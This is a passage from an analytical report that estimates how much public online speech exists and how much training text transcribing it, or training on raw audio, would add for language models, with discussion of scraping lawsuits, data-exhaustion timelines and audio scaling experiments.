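| Radio archives | – | 60 million | Guessed |
| Television archives | – | 6 million | Guessed |
| Phone calls | Almost none kept | 225 million a day, unrecorded | Calls estimated; talking time guessed |

The table leaves out Facebook and Instagram. Educating Silicon suggests that Instagram's short videos could rival TikTok's, but has no count for them.

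### What can developers actually reach?

Some recordings disappear soon after people post them. In the TikTok samples, 23% of posts had been deleted, another 23% were private, and 7% were under review. Deletions rose from 12% of posts after 26 days to 20% after 215 days. TikTok reports removing only about 1% of posts, so users probably made most of the deletions. A developer who collects videos as they appear can therefore have recordings that nobody can download later.

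Licensing greatly reduces the amount of speech that developers can use with permission. The Creative Commons videos in versions 2 and 3 of the YODAS dataset total 1.65 million hours, less than 0.1% of the hours on YouTube. The dataset doesn't include every openly licensed video, but a developer who wants hundreds of millions of hours has to use material whose owners never gave permission.

YouTube has also made automated downloading harder, which makes it harder to measure how much audio the site holds. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks internet addresses that send too many requests, and attributes this partly to companies scraping videos to train AI. YouTube has also begun to replace its old streaming system, which made each audio file's web address easy to find, with one that is harder to download from. The change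 disrupted yt-dlp, the free program that many researchers use, including the TubeStats group.

Google, which owns YouTube, doesn't face these obstacles. An Omdia analyst calls YouTube's videos the backbone of the video data used to train Google's Gemini AI model. Google had already trained its Universal Speech Model on 12 million hours from YouTube, about 0.5% of the current total.

Other companies face lawsuits in the United States, many of them under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Courts must decide whether YouTube's defences count as such measures. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a New York judge ruled that OpenAI had not violated this ban by ignoring robots.txt, a file websites use to ask crawlers to stay away. YouTube,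 by contrast, uses a "rolling cipher" designed to prevent unauthorised downloads. A judge let a claim proceed for that reason in a case about reaction videos, unrelated to AI, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026).

Judges in the AI cases have mostly taken the same view so far. In April 2026, one refused to dismiss Sony's claim that the music generator Udio broke the law by scraping YouTube (Whitford, 2026, *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain*). Video creators won similar rulings against Snap in August (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*) and against TikTok's owner in October (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). A week later, MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reported that a suit against Apple could proceed. A New York judge has also let a case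 against the video company Runway continue (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

These rulings only allow the cases to go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the claims are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would be illegal, so no court has yet found that any of these companies broke the law. The cases concern music and video generators, but a company that downloads YouTube audio to transcribe it would have to get past the same defences.

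Nvidia has offered the most far-reaching defence, arguing that the DMCA lets people get around measures that only prevent copying, so that the public can make fair use of a work (Kim, 2026, *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*). At a hearing in July, the judge questioned whether the creators' complaint was really about copyright (Miller, 2026, *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute*). Since anyone can watch a public YouTube video, much depends on whether the rolling cipher controls access or only copying. When Whitford wrote about the Udio case in April, Sony was still waiting for an appeal decision that could help settle whether such claims apply to scraping.

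## How much text would transcription add for language models?

Transcribing all the public speech online would give language models about 8 to 22 trillion tokens of text, before any filtering. This assumes 11,200 tokens an hour and the 0.7 to 2 billion hours of speech that were probably online at the end of 2025. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 language model, on 15 trillion tokens, so the transcripts would be about the size of one large training set from that year. Training sets have been growing so fast that the transcripts would postpone a shortage of text by a few months at most.

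### Why the estimates differ

The blog Educating Silicon estimates that transcribing YouTube would yield 7 trillion tokens, based on 2.5 billion hours of video, a quarter of which it counts as useful speech. It adds 4.9 trillion tokens from TikTok, 0.75 trillion from podcasts, 0.6 trillion from radio archives and under 0.1 trillion from television, for a total of about 13 trillion. The total excludes Instagram's short videos, which the blog estimates could add another 5 trillion.

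The YouTube figure depends mostly on the assumption that speech makes up a quarter of the total. Using the measured shares of videos with speech, 18% and 54%, gives 5 and 15 trillion tokens, and assuming nonstop talk in every video gives 28 trillion. For TikTok, using the measured length of videos reduces the estimate from 4.9 trillion tokens to 2.9 trillion, and counting only the posts that are still available leaves about 1.2 trillion.

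The lowest and highest estimates for YouTube are both informal. The lowest assumes that only 5% of the hours are public and good enough to use, and gets 1.8 trillion tokens at two tokens per word. At the usual 0.75 words per token, it would be 1.2 trillion. The highest treats every minute of video as conversation and gets 30 trillion words, or 40 trillion tokens. But its stated upload rate of 50 hours a minute would produce only about 3.5 trillion words over 15 years. Reaching 30 trillion would take closer to 500 hours a minute, which is more than users uploaded in YouTube's early years.

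Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that AI can keep improving through scale alone, expect YouTube transcripts to add little training text. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they estimate that YouTube has 150 billion minutes of video, or 2.5 billion hours. (Narayanan has also said "150 billion hours" on a podcast, but the figure in minutes must be right.) They argue that most of this video has little or no usable audio, so transcribing it would yield "much less" than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. That is true if speech fills well under 54% of the hours, which is plausible but hasn't been measured.

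They also expect that removing duplicates and poor transcripts would shrink the yield at least tenfold. Duplicates made up only about a fifth of YODAS v3, so removing them would probably not shrink it that much, but quality filters might. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting a model's performance. If transcripts were no better than web pages, removing duplicates and filtering for quality would reduce 7 trillion tokens to between 0.5 and 2.2 trillion. However, Educating Silicon's quarter is already meant to exclude useless videos, so this calculation partly filters the same material twice.

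| Estimate for YouTube | Hours of video | Share counted as speech | Tokens, at 0.75 words per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower informal estimate | 2 billion | 5% | 1.2 trillion |
| Educating Silicon | 2.5 billion | 25% | 7 trillion |
| The same, with measured shares of videos | 2.5 billion | 18% to 54% | 5 to 15 trillion |
| AI as Normal Technology | 2.5 billion | Less than half | Much less than 15 trillion |
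| The same hours, all speech | 2.5 billion | 100% | 28 trillion |
| Higher informal estimate | 3.3 billion | 100% | 40 trillion |

Epoch AI estimated in the 2022 version of its paper on running out of data that YouTube gains 130 billion to 1.3 trillion words of speech each year. At 500 hours of uploads a minute and a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, this implies that people are talking for about 5% to 55% of the video's running time, which covers nearly all the shares in the table except nonstop talk.

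The same version put all digitally recorded speech, most of it private, at about 1.5 × 10^17 words, thousands of times more than YouTube holds. This is hard to believe. Educating Silicon estimates that humanity produces 115 trillion words a day in speech and writing, so the recorded stock would equal three and a half years of everything people say and write, even though most speech is never recorded.

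### How long would the extra text last?

Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock of public human-written text at 300 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. To calculate the effective stock, they estimated the raw text on web pages that search engines cover at 510 trillion tokens, discarded low-quality text to leave 10% to 40% of it, and multiplied the remainder by up to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

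They also found that the training sets of notable language models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that continues, a larger stock delays the date at which one training run uses all of it by:

*years gained = ln(1 + extra tokens ÷ stock) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)*

For 7 trillion extra tokens, the delay is ln(1.023) ÷ ln(2.4) = 0.026 years, or about 10 days. If developers repeat the transcripts five times, the 7 trillion tokens count as 35 trillion and the delay is 46 days. With a more recent growth rate from Epoch AI, 3.7 times a year, the delays are 6 and 31 days.

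| Extra text | Used once, 2.4× growth | Used five times, 2.4× growth | Used once, 3.7× growth | Used five times, 3.7× growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 trillion (YouTube after a tenfold cut) | 1 day | 5 days | Under 1 day | 3 days |
| 7 trillion (YouTube) | 10 days | 46 days | 6 days | 31 days |
| 13 trillion (all public audio, 2024) | 18 days | 82 days | 12 days | 55 days |
| 22 trillion (high estimate, end of 2025) | 30 days | 130 days | 20 days | 87 days |

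The columns for text used five times are the fairer comparison, because the 300 trillion figure already allows for repetition. They may still overstate the amount of usable text, because they include every transcript regardless of quality.

Other uncertainties affect the date far more. At the 2.4 growth rate, the date is 2.6 years later at the top of the confidence interval than at the bottom. Developers can also overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that overtraining by a factor of five would use up the stock a year earlier. Even adding the text of private messages and closed social networks, which they estimate at quadrillions of tokens, would delay the date by only about a year and a half.

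Transcripts look larger when compared with a single training set. In July 2026, the company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Willison (2026). YouTube's 7 trillion tokens would be 16% of that. FineWeb, a widely used collection of English web pages, has 15 trillion tokens, but Educating Silicon notes that removing all duplicates would leave only 3 to 4 trillion. YouTube's transcripts would be almost twice that amount.

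Growth in the size of training sets may have slowed. Inkling's training set is three times the size of Llama 3's after a little over two years, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about seven times as large. One model is weak evidence, especially as the leading companies keep the sizes of their training sets secret. If training sets grew at Inkling's pace, about 1.6 times a year, 7 trillion tokens of transcripts used once would last 17 days instead of 10.

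If a quarter of the video uploaded to YouTube each year is speech, transcribing it would add about 0.7 trillion tokens a year. That is about 1% of the 63 trillion tokens a developer would need to expand a 45-trillion-token dataset to 2.4 times its size.

### Are transcripts worth their count?

These calculations treat all tokens as equal, so a minute of small talk counts as much as a paragraph from a textbook. Developers have reasons besides volume to want transcripts. In April 2024, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. A million hours is about 11 billion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues infer from GPT-4's training compute that it was trained on roughly 13 trillion tokens, so the transcripts would have made up about 0.1% of its training data.

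Narayanan and Kapoor think such transcripts are valuable because they show a model what spoken conversation looks like. People interrupt each other, ask for clarification and change their minds mid-sentence. Chatbots have to handle this, but people edit most of it out when they write. Models already had some exposure to transcribed speech. Willison points out that The Pile, a public training collection that many developers used, included the captions of about 170,000 YouTube videos.

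OpenAI's competitors were also short of text. According to Fortune (2024), Meta's executives discussed paying $10 a book for new releases or buying the publisher Simon & Schuster. Google told Fortune that it trained AI on some YouTube content under contracts with individual creators.

Transcripts may be most useful for languages with little published writing. YODAS v3 lists 73 languages with more than 5,000 hours each. At the rate for English speech, 5,000 hours contain 56 million tokens, about as many as 470 books. That would add little to the text available in English but could add a lot for a language with few digitised books. Such languages often also have the least transcribed speech for training a recogniser, so their transcripts are likely to contain more errors.

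Critics raise two main objections, the first of which concerns subject matter. YouTube transcripts contain almost no computer code, and a transcript of a mathematics lecture loses much of the content when the lecturer points at the board and says "this term cancels". A model that already writes fluent English may gain little from more everyday conversation, and it won't get better at programming or medicine without text about them.

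This objection also affects how to interpret scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as its training set grows. Researchers usually measure them by taking larger samples of one mixture, so ten times as much text includes ten times as much code and mathematics. Adding trillions of tokens of conversation changes the mixture, so it may not bring the improvement the formulas predict.

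The second objection is that transcription fails on the most informative words. A speech recogniser relies partly on which words usually occur together, so it may replace the unfamiliar name of a drug or theorem with more common words. A language model trained on the transcript then learns the error. Slang and strong accents cause similar errors, which can leave whole groups of speakers poorly represented. Better recognisers reduce these errors. Discarding uncertain passages may also reduce them, but it could remove the technical material first.

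The closest thing to a measurement comes from SODA, a family of audio models by Manakul and colleagues. They trained a preliminary version, with 600 million parameters, on 500 billion tokens of YouTube speech in eight languages and its transcripts. They then tested it on HellaSwag, a written test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings. It scored 26.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. A later version of the same size, trained on English data that included a second speech dataset and 5% ordinary web text, scored 35.8%.

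That comparison is weak evidence about transcripts alone, because the researchers changed three things at once. Also, only about 3% to 4% of the tokens in the first model's training data were text, and the rest encoded sound. In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of web text, the researchers trained small models on 10 billion tokens each, with 0% to 50% from the web. Raising the web share from 0% to 2.5% greatly improved how well the models predicted written text, and larger shares helped further. So a little web text taught the models something that the transcripts had not. But the test text also came from the web, which gives web training an advantage. A fairer test for a chatbot developer would add transcripts to a large text mixture and measure both conversational ability and knowledge.

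### Training on the audio itself

Developers can also skip transcription and train on audio tokens, which makes the supply look much larger. Manakul's group used 164,000 hours of English audio from YODAS, which they list as about 131 billion tokens. Transcripts of the same hours would contain roughly 1.8 billion text tokens, about one-seventieth as many.

The real difference is less than half as large, because Manakul and colleagues put every recording into the training data twice, once with the transcript before the audio and once after it. The 131 billion tokens include both copies and their transcripts. Counted once, the audio alone is 59 billion tokens. Their software encodes each second of audio in 12.5 steps of eight codes, or 100 tokens. A transcript needs three or four tokens per second, so the ratio of audio to text tokens is between 25 and 32 to one.

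Those extra tokens don't add any words. In each step, the first code mainly captures what the speaker is saying, while the other seven describe the voice, the room and the background noise. The total also depends on the software. Xiaomi counts 6.25 audio tokens per second for MiMo-Audio, a sixteenth of SODA's rate. At SODA's rate, the same hours of audio would come to 38 trillion tokens instead of 2.4 trillion.

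More detail can even make it harder for a model to learn language. Manakul and colleagues trained one model on only the first code and another on all eight, with the same number of tokens. Given pairs of spoken sentences, the one-code model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence 58.6% of the time, and the eight-code model 50.9%, barely better than chance. This may be partly because 30 billion tokens cover eight times as many hours of speech when each step uses one code instead of eight. The eight-code model was better at detecting changes in a recording's sound, such as a new speaker, scoring 70.1% against 67.3%.

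The group also studied how audio models should grow. They trained 64 models with seven different computing budgets and looked for the best balance between the size of the model and the amount of data. With *C* for computing power, they found:

*best number of training tokens ∝ C^0.579*

*best number of parameters ∝ C^0.367*

Ten times the computing power therefore requires 3.8 times as much data but a model only 2.3 times as large. In the best-known study of text models, data and model size both grow by a factor of about 3.2. Manakul and colleagues suggest that each audio token carries less information than a text token, so a model needs more of them to learn as much. The exact values are uncertain. The exponents should add up to about 1, because computing power is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, but they add up to 0.95. The largest computing budget tested was also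 small compared with those of commercial models.

If the pattern holds, training on sound increases the demand for data as well as the apparent supply. It also doesn't replace written text. Manakul and colleagues trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters on the same 500 billion tokens, mostly audio. One began as a text model and the other started from scratch. After training, the one that began as a text model scored higher on HellaSwag (47.1% against 44.5%) but did much worse at speech recognition, getting 17.3% of words wrong against 7.0%.

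Villalobos and colleagues tried to put video on the same scale as text in an appendix to their paper. They took a low estimate of the information in an image, three text tokens, and a high one, the hundreds of tokens that image software often uses. The geometric average is about 30. They then treated each second of video as a separate image and assumed ten years of uploads at YouTube's present rate:

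*1 trillion seconds a year × 30 tokens × 10 years = 300 trillion tokens*

The paper gives the result as 100 trillion tokens. It then divides by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to estimate 1,350 trillion tokens for all online video. Both numbers fit a rate of 10 tokens per second, so the researchers may have changed the rate without updating the results. At 30 tokens per second, all online video would yield about 4,300 trillion tokens, several times the raw text on the indexed web. If that rate is right, the paper's conclusion that video would not significantly change the exhaustion date is weaker than it appears.

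They acknowledge in a footnote that it may not be, because most of the useful information in a video could be in the spoken words. They estimate that speech contains no more than 4 or 5 tokens per second, and ordinary talk is closer to 3. At that rate, ten years of uploads would contain about 30 trillion tokens if people talked the whole time, or about 7 trillion if they talked for a quarter of it, which is the same as Educating Silicon's estimate for YouTube.
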